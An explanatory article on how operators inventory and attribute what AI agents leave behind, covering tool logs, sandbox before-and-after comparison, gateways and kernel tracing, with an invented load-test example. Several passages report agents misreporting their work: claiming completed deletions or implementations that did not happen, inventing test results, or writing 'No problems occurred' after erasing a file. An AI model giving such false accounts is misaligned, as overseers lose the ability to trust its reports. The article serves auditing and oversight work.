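# Inventorying and attributing artifacts created by AI agents

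## What an agent leaves behind, and what a complete list would contain

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by acting on other systems, with little human direction of individual steps. It may edit files, run programs, rent computers or post messages, and many of the results remain after it stops. An inventory of agent artifacts is a list of those results. Attribution means linking each one to the agent session that produced it and to the person or organisation behind that session. Both are harder than they sound, partly because an agent can work without anyone watching. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the open-source agent framework OpenClaw, notes that an agent's commands may run without a user's immediate confirmation and that their side effects can go unnoticed.

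### How an agent acts, and why its effects outlast it

A language model by itself only produces text. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes agents built on these models as acting mostly by issuing commands to tools, which are other pieces of software. The code around the model, called scaffolding, sends it the task and a description of the available tools, such as a command line or a cloud provider's programming interface. The model replies with text that names a tool and fills in the details. The scaffolding executes the command, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model produces a final answer or reaches some limit.

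Nothing in this loop undoes an agent's effects when the conversation ends or is erased. If the agent rents a virtual machine (a computer that exists as software on a cloud provider's hardware), the machine keeps running, and costing money, until somebody stops it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that file writes and outbound requests remain after the turns that caused them are removed. Removed text can also keep affecting the model. In 25 of 63 audited cases, computation that the model's server had retained from an abandoned branch of work changed a later protected decision, although the request no longer contained the discarded text.

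A run is one bounded session of an agent, from its task to its stop, including any subagents (further agents that it starts to do part of the work). In practice, the boundary can be unclear. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues kept OpenClaw agents running around the clock for two weeks in February 2026. OpenClaw by default wakes each agent every 30 minutes to check for work, so the operator has to decide where one run ends and the next begins. Subagents also make the boundary harder to determine. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observed in *Visibility into AI Agents* that no methods existed for determining when an agent had created a subagent. OpenClaw records subagent runs in a file, but a script that contacts a model provider directly would presumably leave no entry in it.

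The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for what it does. *Agents of Chaos* uses "owner" for roughly this role. The "deployer" in the 2024 visibility paper is often a different party. It serves the agent to users and can generally see everything the agent outputs, whereas an operator who is only a customer may see less.

An artifact is anything that exists after a run, did not exist before it, and exists because of it. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same test to bytes on disk. The broader definition also covers things that are not files and lasting changes to things that already existed, including deletions, which an inventory of new objects alone would miss. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits, in which writes account for 44% of the harmful operations and deletions for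 39%.

### An invented run with twelve artifacts

In an invented example, a company asks an agent to load-test a web service, which means sending it heavy artificial traffic to find out where it slows down. The agent has a working directory, access to the company's code repository and cloud account, and an internet connection. It runs for two hours and leaves behind twelve artifacts.

| No. | Artifact | What produced it | Where it lies |
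|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A scratch script | A command from the agent | Workspace |
| 2 | A session database | The agent's framework | Workspace |
| 3 | A new line in the project's instruction file for agents | A command from the agent | Workspace |
| 4 | A commit (a saved set of code changes) | A command from the agent | Operator's repository |
| 5 | A pull request (a proposal to merge those changes) | A command from the agent | Operator's repository |
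| 6 | A virtual machine | A command from the agent | Operator's cloud account |
| 7 | A disk | The cloud provider, automatically with the machine | Operator's cloud account |
| 8 | An access key (a credential for the cloud account) | A command from the agent | Operator's cloud account |
| 9 | A scheduled cloud job | A script that the agent ran | Operator's cloud account |
| 10 | A log store | A cloud service, by itself | Operator's cloud account |
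| 11 | A comment on an issue tracker | A command from the agent | Another organisation's system |
| 12 | A text on a public paste site, where anyone can post | A script that the agent ran | The paste site's system |

The instruction-file line (3) may be among the most durable items here, though it looks the most trivial. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) explains that coding agents append instruction files to the model's prompt. Several different agents use one such format, AGENTS.md, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026), so a line that one product wrote can steer another. The line stays in the workspace's copy of the project until someone commits it, and after that it is copied along with the code.

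Only seven of the twelve artifacts came directly from a command that the agent issued. If the operator lists only those seven, without reading the scripts, the list's precision (the share of listed items that are the agent's) is 100%, but its recall (the share of the agent's artifacts that are listed) is 7 out of 12, or 58%. Suppose the operator then adds every resource that appeared in the cloud account during the two hours. This adds the disk, the scheduled job and the log store, but also, say, five resources that colleagues created. The list now has fifteen items, ten of them correct, so recall rises to 83% and precision falls to 67%. The session database and the paste are still missing.

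Precision is easier to measure than recall. An operator can check precision by examining each listed item, but calculating recall requires the total number of artifacts. The example stipulates a total of twelve, but in a real run the operator doesn't start with that number.

### Where artifacts lie

The agent's workspace is the machine or container in which it works, including the parts outside the project folder that its user never opens. The operator has more visibility and control here than anywhere else, because it controls the disk and can examine or delete every file. Yu and colleagues distinguish the output that a user asked for from residue, the data that the agent's own framework stores. Residue can be far larger than the output. On a task whose product was a 39-byte summary file, frameworks left between 128 KB and 1 MB, up to 24,033 times the size of the file. The ratio is extreme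 because the file was deliberately tiny. In a production system that the same researchers measured, one task retained 131 MB, of which 79 MB was framework residue and 2.6 MB was delivered work. Some of this material is stored in hidden folders in the home directory, and sometimes the requested output is too. One framework answered all ten questions in a pair of test suites correctly but saved the deliverables in its own private store, so they did not appear in the shared workspace.

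Harm also extends beyond the project folder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* places 42% of its reports outside the project: 15% in system files, 14% in users' other files and 13% in secrets such as credentials. These cases were either reported because something went wrong or built as attacks, so the figure is weak evidence of how often an ordinary run affects files outside the project. It does show that searching only the project folder is too narrow.

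The operator still has authority over its own repositories and cloud accounts, but it depends on someone else's tools to see what happened in them. A cloud provider keeps a record of requests that create, change or delete resources, and the operator can find out what that record includes. Deletion is also less final here. Removing the virtual machine (6) may leave its disk (7) behind, and colleagues may have copied the commit (4) to their own computers. Anyone who obtained the access key (8) could have used it to create more resources, which disabling the key would not remove.

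On systems that belong to others, the operator has neither the host's records nor the host's authority. According to the 2024 visibility paper, the deployer generally has access to all of an agent's outputs, while the provider of an outside service knows only those that concern its service. The account that posted the comment (11) may be able to delete it, though subscribers to the tracker may already have received it by email. If the script posted the paste (12) without an account, only the site can take it down.

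The ordering is more reliable for the power to delete than for visibility. A comment on a public issue tracker is easier to read than a database in a hidden folder, if the operator knows which tracker to check.

### Does it exist, which run made it, and can anyone undo it?

People often treat these three questions as one, and evidence for one of them says little about the others.

A command in a log shows that an agent tried to create an artifact, but not that the artifact exists now. The command may have failed, or the resource it created may have since expired. The agent's closing message is even weaker evidence. *Agents of Chaos* describes several occasions on which agents reported a task complete while the state of the system contradicted them, including claims to have deleted confidential information that remained accessible.

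An operator may know that an artifact exists without knowing who or what created it. The operator of the load test may find the access key (8) in its account within minutes and still be unable to tell whether the agent, a colleague or another agent made it. The usual obstacle is shared credentials. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites industry figures according to which 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right and 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the secret strings programs use to identify themselves to a service. These figures are second-hand. When ten runs share one key, the service's log records the key but not which run used it. Knowing which model was involved doesn't identify the run either, because the same model can drive thousands of simultaneous processes for different people.

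Being able to attribute an artifact is separate from being able to reverse it. Chan, Wei and colleagues treat attribution and rollback (voiding or undoing an agent's actions) as distinct functions of the infrastructure they propose, and warn that some actions are difficult to undo in practice. An operator can delete a virtual machine without knowing its origin, at the risk of destroying a colleague's work. It can also know exactly which run posted the paste and still be unable to remove it. In *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that carry state from one task to the next, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues write that external effects such as payments and messages often can't be literally undone because the agent does not own them. They can only be compensated for, with a refund or a correction posted under the mistaken comment. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey expose any rollback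 mechanism. These works are research papers, not commercial products, but the count suggests that rollback has received little attention.

An inventory serves two purposes, and both need all three answers. One is revocation, which means ending an artifact's effect by deleting, disabling, expiring or reversing it. The other is judging how long the run's artifacts can keep affecting the world, which may be far longer than two hours.

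### The case for keeping activity logs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) makes the fullest argument about which records to keep, with the aim of explaining accidents. It notes that public databases of AI incidents rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, which leave out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning or its browser history. Without that material, an investigator can say what happened but not why. The paper sorts possible causes into system factors (training, standing instructions, scaffolding), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent encountered) and cognitive errors, such as overlooking an input or choosing a bad course of action. It then matches each kind of evidence to the causes it could reveal. User prompts could reveal only contextual factors, while the model's reasoning text, its actions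 and the log's metadata could reveal causes in all three groups.

They recommend an activity log that covers the inputs and outputs of every component, including the scaffolding as well as the model, along with timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data, and an identifier for the model or component. For each tool, developers should also record what the agent did or tried to do, any errors, how the agent gained access (with the user's credentials, the developer's, or an account that it created itself), and the state of the tool before, during and after the interaction. Their example of tool state is the contents of a shopping cart.

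Ezell and colleagues focus on causes, but an inventory needs much of the same information. Session identifiers and timestamps connect an artifact to a run. The record of access shows which credentials the operator may have to withdraw, and comparing tool state before and after gives direct evidence that something changed.

Complete logs take up storage and put privacy at risk, since they may contain whatever the user typed and whatever the agent read. As a compromise, the authors propose keeping everything for a default period and extending it when an investigation requires, or from the outset when the agent's task or tools make incidents more likely or more severe. They cite Anthropic's practice at the time, which was 30 days by default and up to two years for detected violations of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements under which the companies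 store nothing by default, and the authors concede that a fuller investigation may be impossible in those cases. The 2024 visibility paper adds that significant impacts may arise after an agent's lifetime, so logs may have to be kept long after the agent has stopped running. For example, if the access key (8) is valid for a year but the log is kept for only 30 days, the key will still work for about eleven months after the proof of who made it is gone.

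Logs can also be incomplete. Ezell and colleagues mention that an agent's browser snapshots may not reveal whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. The gap is wider for an inventory, because the cloud provider made the disk (7) and the log store (10) for its own reasons, and they may never appear in anything the agent sent or received. What gets recorded also varies by framework. The OpenClaw study found paired records of tool calls and their results in that framework's session files, but its comparison with earlier literature lists no structured record of tool calls for AutoGen, another framework. An activity log is therefore good evidence of which run made something, but much poorer evidence of everything that exists.

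A complete inventory would have one entry for each artifact, with enough detail for a stranger to find it. For the scheduled job (9), the entry would give the job's name and cloud account, when it was created, the script that created it, the command that launched the script, the agent's run, the person the run was for, the job's permissions, when it will next fire, and who can delete it. The inventory also needs a date, because the job may write new files or start new machines each time it fires. Those also exist because of the run, so a list that was complete when the agent stopped can be incomplete by the next morning.

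## Bounding the workspace so that changes can be compared before and after

An operator can list what a run left behind without observing any of the agent's actions. The operator runs the agent inside a boundary, records everything inside it before and after the run, and compares the two records. The comparison doesn't depend on how a change was made. If the agent starts a script that starts another script that writes a file, the file shows up as clearly as one the agent wrote directly.

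Comparing a bounded workspace before and after a run is the only method that guarantees a complete list of what the agent changed. The guarantee holds only if the agent cannot change anything outside the boundary, nobody else changes anything inside it during the run, and the before and after records are detailed enough to reveal every change.

*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark that applies the method to database tables, writes the comparison as subtraction of sets. If T_before and T_after are the contents before and after the run, then

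- added = T_after \ T_before (everything in the second record that is missing from the first)
- deleted = T_before \ T_after (everything in the first record that is missing from the second)

Items that appear in both records with different contents form a separate set of modifications. A file that the agent creates and then deletes appears in none of the sets. This is correct for an inventory of what remains, though an investigator might still want to know about the file.

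### The steps, and what can go wrong at each

The operator starts with a fresh workspace and a fresh home directory. Linux programs read the home directory's location from a setting that the operator can change, so Yu and colleagues pointed that setting at a folder inside the sandbox (the closed environment in which the agent runs). The frameworks then saved their hidden databases in that folder, so the comparison could include them.

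The timing of the first record affects the result. Yu and colleagues took theirs after each framework had finished its setup. One framework, InfiAgent, copies the task's documents into its private store during setup, so those copies counted as already present. On the main test, InfiAgent's average is 2.12 MB without the copies and 2.72 MB with them. An inventory should take its first record before setup, because the copies stay on the disk and may contain confidential input.

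The researchers at first treated a file as unchanged if its size was unchanged, which would miss an agent changing a port number in a configuration file from 8080 to 9090. They rechecked the 509 runs of their main study and found no sign of such a rewrite, but the released version of their tool also computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes when the contents do. Hashing takes longer than reading file sizes, but only hashing meets the condition of revealing every change.

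After the run, the operator stops whatever the agent left running and takes the second record. This has to happen before the sandbox is removed, and many frameworks remove it automatically when a task ends.

Comparing the two records produces a list of changes that the operator still has to classify. Yu and colleagues used file locations to separate the agent's output from framework residue. In the production task that left 131 MB behind, 49.2 MB fell into a third category, input material that the framework had copied. Sorting by location can misclassify files, however. InfiAgent saved its deliverables in the home directory, so a rule that treated everything there as residue would have discarded them.

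Comparing the workspace before and after a run shows what changed, but not whether the agent was allowed to make each change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines collateral damage as writes outside an explicit set of authorised ones, and points out that agents can complete a task while making such writes. Somebody has to write down the authorised set, preferably before the run, when the results can't influence it.

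### Choosing the boundary and the means of comparison

The usual boundary is a container, which gives a group of programs its own view of the files and isolates the group from other programs on the same machine. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so the boundary also encloses system files and background services, but it uses more memory and starts more slowly. Either can use copy-on-write storage, which leaves the original data in place and saves only what changes. This makes it practical to record the workspace often. *DeltaBox* (2026), which describes a system for saving and restoring agent sandboxes, gives the time for a snapshot with common Linux storage tools as 10 to 100 milliseconds.

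Many operators already have tools that seem to provide a full before-and-after comparison but cover much less. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code that checkpoints track only direct edits made through its file tools, so they miss changes the agent makes with shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that Git, the standard version-control program, skips files the user has told it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones, and keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete.

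| Means of comparison | What it covers | What it misses on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code checkpoints | Files that the agent edits with its file tools | Files that shell commands change |
| Git | Tracked files in one repository | Ignored files and everything outside the repository |
| Snapshots in the ZFS or Btrfs filesystems | All files under folders chosen beforehand | Who made each change; running processes |
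| OverlayFS, which puts a writable layer over read-only files | All file changes in that layer, as one total | Which command made each change; running processes |
| Sandbox checkpoints, such as those of Podman or E2B | Files and running processes | Anything outside the sandbox |

None of these covers changes on remote services. If the operator only needs a list of changed files, the simplest adequate choice is probably a container whose entire writable layer they can inspect. If they also need to know which command made each change, they need more frequent records.

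### Why each run needs its own sandbox

AgentFootprint, a benchmark by Yu and colleagues, is the largest application of this method to what agents leave on disk. It covers 1,061 sandboxed runs of eight agent frameworks. In the main test, all eight frameworks used the same model and tools and ran each of ten tasks three times. Each task had ten documents of about 60 KB and five questions about them.

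Five frameworks stored data and answered every question correctly. Their average storage ranged from 0.32 MB per task for CrewAI to 5.10 MB for LangGraph, a 15.7-fold difference. SmolAgents also answered every question correctly but left no data.

Much of this variation comes from the software around the model. When the researchers replayed the same script of three file reads and an answer through the seven frameworks that store data, the amount retained varied 6.7-fold. Run length also matters, because some frameworks save the entire conversation again at every step. Under LangGraph, checking a 2 KB status file 200 times left 323 MB. An operator can't infer from the task how much data a run will leave, and has to measure it for the framework and settings in use.

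Measuring disk usage on a shared machine wouldn't have produced these figures, because a run spreads its data across working folders, session databases, hidden folders and caches that other runs also write to. If two runs add records to the same database, comparing disk usage before and after either run shows that the file grew, but either run could have caused the growth.

Sharing a session can also increase the amount of data to attribute. Ten identical LangGraph tasks retained 5.8 MB in total when each had its own sandbox, but 95.2 MB when they shared one session, because each new task saved the accumulated history of the earlier ones. Much of what the tenth task wrote in the shared session was therefore a copy of material from the first nine, but attribution by timestamp would assign all of it to the tenth.

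Isolating the workspace seems to matter more than which isolation method is used. The main study used redirected folders instead of full containers. When the researchers repeated three LangGraph tasks in Docker containers, the measurements changed by at most 8.5%, which is within the normal variation between repetitions. However, this was a small check on one framework, and the redirected folders didn't cover the system's temporary directories.

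### What the retained data is good for

Yu and colleagues scored eight frameworks from 0 to 3 on whether the data left on disk after a run could reconstruct the conversation that the model had received at each step. Six scored 3. To check this, they placed a logging program between the frameworks and the model provider and recorded 194 requests. They then rebuilt the conversations from the data on disk, using the log only to identify the boundaries between calls. All 194 matched, including the arguments and results of tool calls, but only two of the six frameworks had stored the agent's standing instructions.

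The researchers also tested whether the data was enough to continue a session. They told each agent a code, ended the process, started a new one and asked for the code. The six frameworks with the top score returned it. CrewAI, which scored 1, had no record of the code, and SmolAgents had retained nothing to resume from.

The usefulness of a framework's records depends on which data it stores, and their size is a poor guide. The OpenAI Agents SDK kept 0.33 MB per task and a full history, while CrewAI kept 0.32 MB without a record of individual calls.

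Cleaning up can remove evidence that operators need to trace other artifacts. The session database in the load test (2) perhaps should not remain, but it may also be the best evidence of how the virtual machine (6) or the scheduled job (9) was created. Deleting it straight after the run would make both harder to trace. Turning storage off causes the same problem. Five frameworks completed a short version of the test about as accurately with storage disabled and left zero bytes, but the operator of such a run would have nothing to consult afterwards.

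### What leftovers do to the next run

A fresh workspace also protects the next agent from the last one's mistakes. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested how well agents continue faulty work that an earlier agent had declared complete. Its tasks came from two existing benchmarks: DeepSWE, in which the agent changes a code repository, and Terminal-Bench, in which it can change a whole machine.

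They built the leftover states in four stages:

1. Agents based on three inexpensive models attempted each task from a clean start, with up to eight hours per run. For DeepSWE, the researchers saved every difference from the original repository. For Terminal-Bench, they saved the sequence of terminal commands and other input.
2. An automatic filter kept runs in which the agent had declared success, the benchmark's hidden tests still failed, and something of substance had changed. The filter ignored build outputs, caches and logs when it judged substance, but these files stayed in the saved state.
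3. Two people independently checked that each attempt was coherent and that the hidden tests matched the request.
4. The researchers rebuilt each state from a clean start. They applied the saved differences to the repository, or replayed the commands on a fresh machine and stored the result with its live processes. They then confirmed that the tests still failed.

This produced 198 leftover states from 111 tasks. The rebuilding step eliminated 5 of 170 repository states and 4 of 37 machine states. These eliminations were few and had several causes, but the higher rate for machine states fits the expectation that a whole machine is harder to reproduce than a set of files.

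Five newer models then received the original requests and the leftover states, with no indication of an earlier attempt. Their success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than from a clean start on the same DeepSWE tasks, and 20.6 to 34.9 points lower on Terminal-Bench. In 58.9% to 88.2% of the failed DeepSWE runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. The models had looked at the inherited changes in every case and mostly kept them. The leftover states were faulty work that looked finished (the median DeepSWE state passed 98.4% of its tests), so these drops don't measure the effect of leftovers in general.

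In one of these runs, Gemini-3.8-Flash inherited a faulty encryption package, ran the visible tests and submitted without changing any files. It closed with the message, "I have implemented the requested encryption package." An operator relying on that message would attribute the package to the wrong run, but comparing the workspace before and after would show that the run changed nothing.

### Staging changes until a person accepts them

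A list of hashes can show that the agent overwrote a file, but it can't restore the old contents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* introduces YoloFS, a filesystem that avoids this problem by keeping the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them.

Every command the agent issues accesses the disk only through YoloFS. When a command writes to a file, YoloFS saves the new version in a separate store. A deletion only marks the path as absent, and a rename only records the new location. The agent sees the files as changed, but the originals stay as they were. YoloFS records each step in a journal. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed, and either commits the changes or aborts them. The agent can do neither, so the user has this list before any change reaches the real files.

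YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command changed. The agent can then return to an earlier snapshot, and the journal keeps the abandoned changes for review. The per-command snapshots link each change to a command, which a comparison of only two records can't do. They also let the agent see effects that aren't apparent from the command's text, such as a harmless-looking build command running a script that deletes source files.

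*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* tests this with 11 tasks in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects. Claude Code running on YoloFS noticed the damage and reversed it in 8 of them. In one of these, a program meant to check code for errors deleted two files, and the agent found this unusual and restored the previous snapshot. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed 10 of the 11 tasks, and in the other it examined the program first and asked the user.

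In one of the 3 tasks that the agent didn't correct, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. The list of changes was complete, and the agent saw the deletion but mistook it for normal deployment behaviour. YoloFS still held the uncorrected changes for review, but the evaluation used an automated stand-in for the user, so it doesn't show how often a person would have caught them. The projects were also tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code, and reviewing thousands of changed files would be much harder.

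On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and needed the user's input 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. OpenAI's Codex did equally well, succeeding 100% of the time with 0.4 interactions per task, so the evidence for staging comes mainly from the 11 tasks with hidden effects. In a test that involved building the Linux kernel, YoloFS was as fast as an ordinary filesystem, except that it took 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

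### What a comparison of the workspace leaves out

For the invented load test, comparing the workspace before and after finds the scratch script (1), the session database (2) and the new line in the instruction file (3) with certainty. If the agent made the commit (4) in a local copy of the repository, new data also appears in Git's folder, but this doesn't show whether the commit reached the shared repository. The comparison gives no direct evidence of the pull request (5), which exists only on the hosting site, or of items 6 to 12, which are also outside the boundary. If only the first three items are counted as found, precision is 100%, and recall is 25% (3 of 12) overall and 100% inside the workspace.

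A list of files omits running processes. *DeltaBox* divides a sandbox's state into files and process memory, and notes that restoring only the files makes the two inconsistent. Some of the Terminal-Bench states in *SWE-Residual* included virtual machines that were still running. An operator therefore also needs a list of processes from before and after the run. A process that keeps running after the second list is made can write new files, which would make the file list out of date within seconds.

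Programs store downloaded packages and model files in shared caches so that later runs don't have to download them again. This sharing makes caches awkward to inventory. Yu and colleagues left such shared material out of their totals and reported its volume separately. That is reasonable for measuring storage, but an inventory built the same way would miss a harmful package that an agent had added to the cache. If the operator includes the cache, another run's downloads may be attributed to this one. Giving each run its own cache lets the operator include it without this confusion, but the runs then have to repeat downloads.

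The network is the largest gap in a before-and-after comparison. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems that save and restore sandboxes, none of which covered the state of remote services. In its example, an agent corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report about it. Restoring the sandbox removes the report but leaves the database changed. The paper's own system records an action that would reverse each remote operation it supports, so it has to observe the agent's requests as they happen, as logs of tool calls and network traffic do. A comparison can also miss what an agent reads. An agent that reads a password file and sends the contents elsewhere may leave the before and after records identical.

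The services can also be moved inside the boundary. *Agent-Diff* redirects all of the agent's network traffic to copies of commercial services, gives each run its own set of database tables, and compares the tables before and after. *ClawsBench* (2026) does much the same with five simulated workplace services. This works well for testing but can't replace a real run, because an email sent to a simulated service reaches nobody. The copies are also incomplete. *Agent-Diff* leaves out internal side effects such as notifications and analytics, which don't matter for its scoring. The log store (10) in the load test is one such side effect.

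With real services, an operator could approximate this by giving each run its own empty cloud account and listing the contents afterwards. That should reveal the virtual machine, disk, key, scheduled job and log store, if the provider's listing is complete. This method would still miss the comment (11) and the paste (12), because the operator can't fully record another organisation's system or stop other people from using it during the run.

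## Recording what an agent creates as it happens

Comparing the workspace before and after the load test identified only three of the test's twelve artifacts with certainty. The others are on systems that the operator can't enclose, so the operator also needs records made while the agent is working. A capture point is a place in a system where software observes an action and records it. The table lists six capture points, starting with the agent and moving outwards. "Harness" is another name for the scaffolding.

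| Capture point | What one entry contains | Load-test artifacts it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | A statement in a closing message, a summary or notes | Whatever the agent mentions |
| The harness's tool log | Tool, arguments, output, time, session | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11 |
| A gateway between agent and tools | Tool, arguments, outcome, time, whether the call was allowed | Those of the same seven whose calls pass through it |
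| The operating system | Process, parent process, file path or network address, time | 1, 2, 3, and network connections |
| The cloud provider's control-plane log | Credential, request, resource, time | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| The network exit | Destination, time, whether the connection was allowed | A connection to the paste site (12) |

Together, the tool log and the control-plane log list ten of the twelve artifacts, a recall of 83%. Only a record of network traffic can show the paste (12), and adding one raises recall to 92%. Adding either an operating-system trace or the workspace comparison reveals the session database (2) and raises recall to 100%. Recall reaches 100% because the invented run includes nothing that all six methods would miss. A real run might include something they would all miss, for example a job that another company's software starts on that company's servers in response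 to a comment the agent posted.

### The agent's own account

An agent's account of its work costs little to produce and may explain what an artifact was for, which most other records don't. It is also the weakest evidence that the artifact exists. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) shows how an account can go wrong even when nobody intends to deceive. When a conversation grows too long, the harness may replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. In Claude Code, *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) found summaries that presented unfinished work as confirmed:

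1. A command runs past its time limit and is killed after printing part of its output.
2. The compaction summary records this partial output as a confirmed result.
3. Later sessions, sometimes with a newer model, accept the summary without checking it.

The paper attributes the failure to treating terminal output as if it had been saved to durable storage. For example, a script might print the names of 40 test accounts before the database has saved any of them. An inventory based on the summary would then list 40 artifacts that don't exist. A killed command may cause the opposite error by leaving a half-written file that no summary mentions.

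Agents also act on these unsupported entries. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traces 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in a summary. Earlier tool output supported only 4 of those entries and contradicted 3, and the other 22 had no support. A summary can therefore mix facts from tools with a model's guesses, and an operator who reads only the summary can't tell them apart. The counts come only from failed runs in ten task scenarios, so they don't measure how often summaries are wrong in general.

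Agents' reports on recent actions can be just as unreliable. In the cases of file damage where *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* could determine the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% recognised the harm and apologised, and 11% gave a false account, such as invented test results. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file. Agents' reports are probably more reliable in ordinary runs than in these reported cases, but an operator needs an inventory most when something has gone wrong.

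### One command can create several artifacts

The harness carries out the agent's tool calls, so its log doesn't depend on what the agent remembers or reports. If a tool does one specific thing, such as editing a named file, the log entry identifies the artifact. A shell command is harder to interpret, because the harness passes text to another program and receives only what that program prints.

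Suppose an agent runs `bash setup.sh`, and the script writes two files, installs a package, schedules a job and uploads a text. The tool log contains one command and none of the five artifacts. If a copy of the script survives, the operator can read it, but that may not identify every artifact because the script may download more code or choose file names while it runs. In the load test, the scheduled job (9) and the paste (12) are missing from the tool log because a script created them.

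Operators can't treat this as a rare exception, because agents can do so much through the shell. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) sorts the tools available in one session of a commercial coding agent into ten classes of effect, from writing a file to reaching a person. The shell alone could produce five of them. The exact number means little, since the list came from the agent itself and covers a single session, but we would expect a general-purpose shell to have many kinds of effect.

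The log can also show a different command from the one that ran. A tool call passes through several programs before it executes, and each may alter its quotation marks, backslashes or length. For *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 47,828 shell calls from 261 Windows sessions in which six developers at a company used Claude Code and Codex. The researchers replayed the calls through substitute programs that recorded the text they received without executing it.

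Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases. Another fault cut off quoted text after 8,186 characters. An operator relying on the tool log could look for a file under a name the command never used, or count artifacts from the part of a script that was cut off and never ran. The cut-off comes from the version of Bash used on Windows, so the 12.0% doesn't carry over to other systems, but all ten harnesses the researchers measured altered some calls.

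### Recording what each command changed

A harness can record a command's effects as well as its text. The test environment of *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, logs each command with its output and any resulting change to the workspace. In one SABER task, this distinguishes a tool call that moves some files from one that deletes a shared cache, though both look plausible.

*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that uses the same idea in real work. Each log entry contains the tool and its inputs, the time, the run, the model, and the files that the step read or wrote, with a hash of each file. The agent has no tool for writing to this log. When the agent runs a shell command, the application compares the working folder before and after, so the two files from `setup.sh` would appear under the command that ran the script.

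Each link between a step and a file has one of three labels:

- **Observed** means that the tool named the file, or that the comparison found a change that no neighbouring step could explain.
- **Inferred** means that the comparison found a change, but a neighbouring step could also have caused it.
- **Declared** means that the only evidence is the model's assertion.

These labels would be useful in any inventory because they let the operator keep doubtful entries without presenting them as established. The application also marks a step when its record of that step may be incomplete. The application compares up to 20,000 files at a time and doesn't hash files larger than 512 MB.

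Like any comparison of files, the method misses changes on remote services. It also reconstructs subagents' work afterwards from their own records. Brueckner and colleagues developed the application themselves, and their evaluation scored the research it produced but did not test the log's accuracy.

### A gateway that records each call before it runs

A gateway is a separate program that receives the agent's tool calls and passes them on. It can record a call before the tool runs, so an entry exists even if the call crashes the agent. It can also produce records in one format for agents built on different frameworks.

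Checking every tool call can add little delay, though speed is a common objection to it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from Aegis, a firewall that allows each call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Aegis records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision, and makes any changes to the records detectable. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. Users are unlikely to notice this, since a model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

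Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. These results suggest that recording before execution is practical, but they are weaker evidence of how complete the records would be in a long, messy run.

Nian and colleagues distinguish between recording an action and recording enough detail to reconstruct it. If a log records that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the returned data, nobody can reconstruct the action from the log. They also show that leaving one required field out of a log's format can make a whole class of questions unanswerable, however many events the log contains.

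The most important field for an inventory is often the identifier that a service assigns to a new resource, which is usually in the service's response. If a gateway saves only the request for the virtual machine (6), the operator can tell that the agent asked for a machine, but not which of the account's machines the request created.

A gateway doesn't record calls that bypass it. For example, it might handle the pull request (5) and the comment (11) while a script uses a cloud credential to call the provider directly. It also records a shell command such as `bash setup.sh` as a single entry, without the individual actions inside it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that attribution is also incomplete, because Aegis records the immediate caller and the session but not the full chain of people and agents that delegated the task.

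### Following a script through the operating system

A program must make a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Software that records these requests can track what a script does without analyzing its code. On Linux, such software usually uses eBPF, a feature that lets small monitoring programs run inside the kernel.

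Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, use eBPF to record both the system's activity and the agent's conversation with its model. Their tool reads the conversation before encryption on the way out and after decryption on the way in. It then uses three clues to link an action to a model response:

- The process that acted is the agent's own or one of its descendants.
- The action followed the response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
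- The response contains a matching detail, such as a file name or web address.

Everything `setup.sh` does on the machine, including its network connections, would normally fall within the agent's process tree. Monitoring slowed three Claude Code tasks by an average of 2.9%, with each task run three times.

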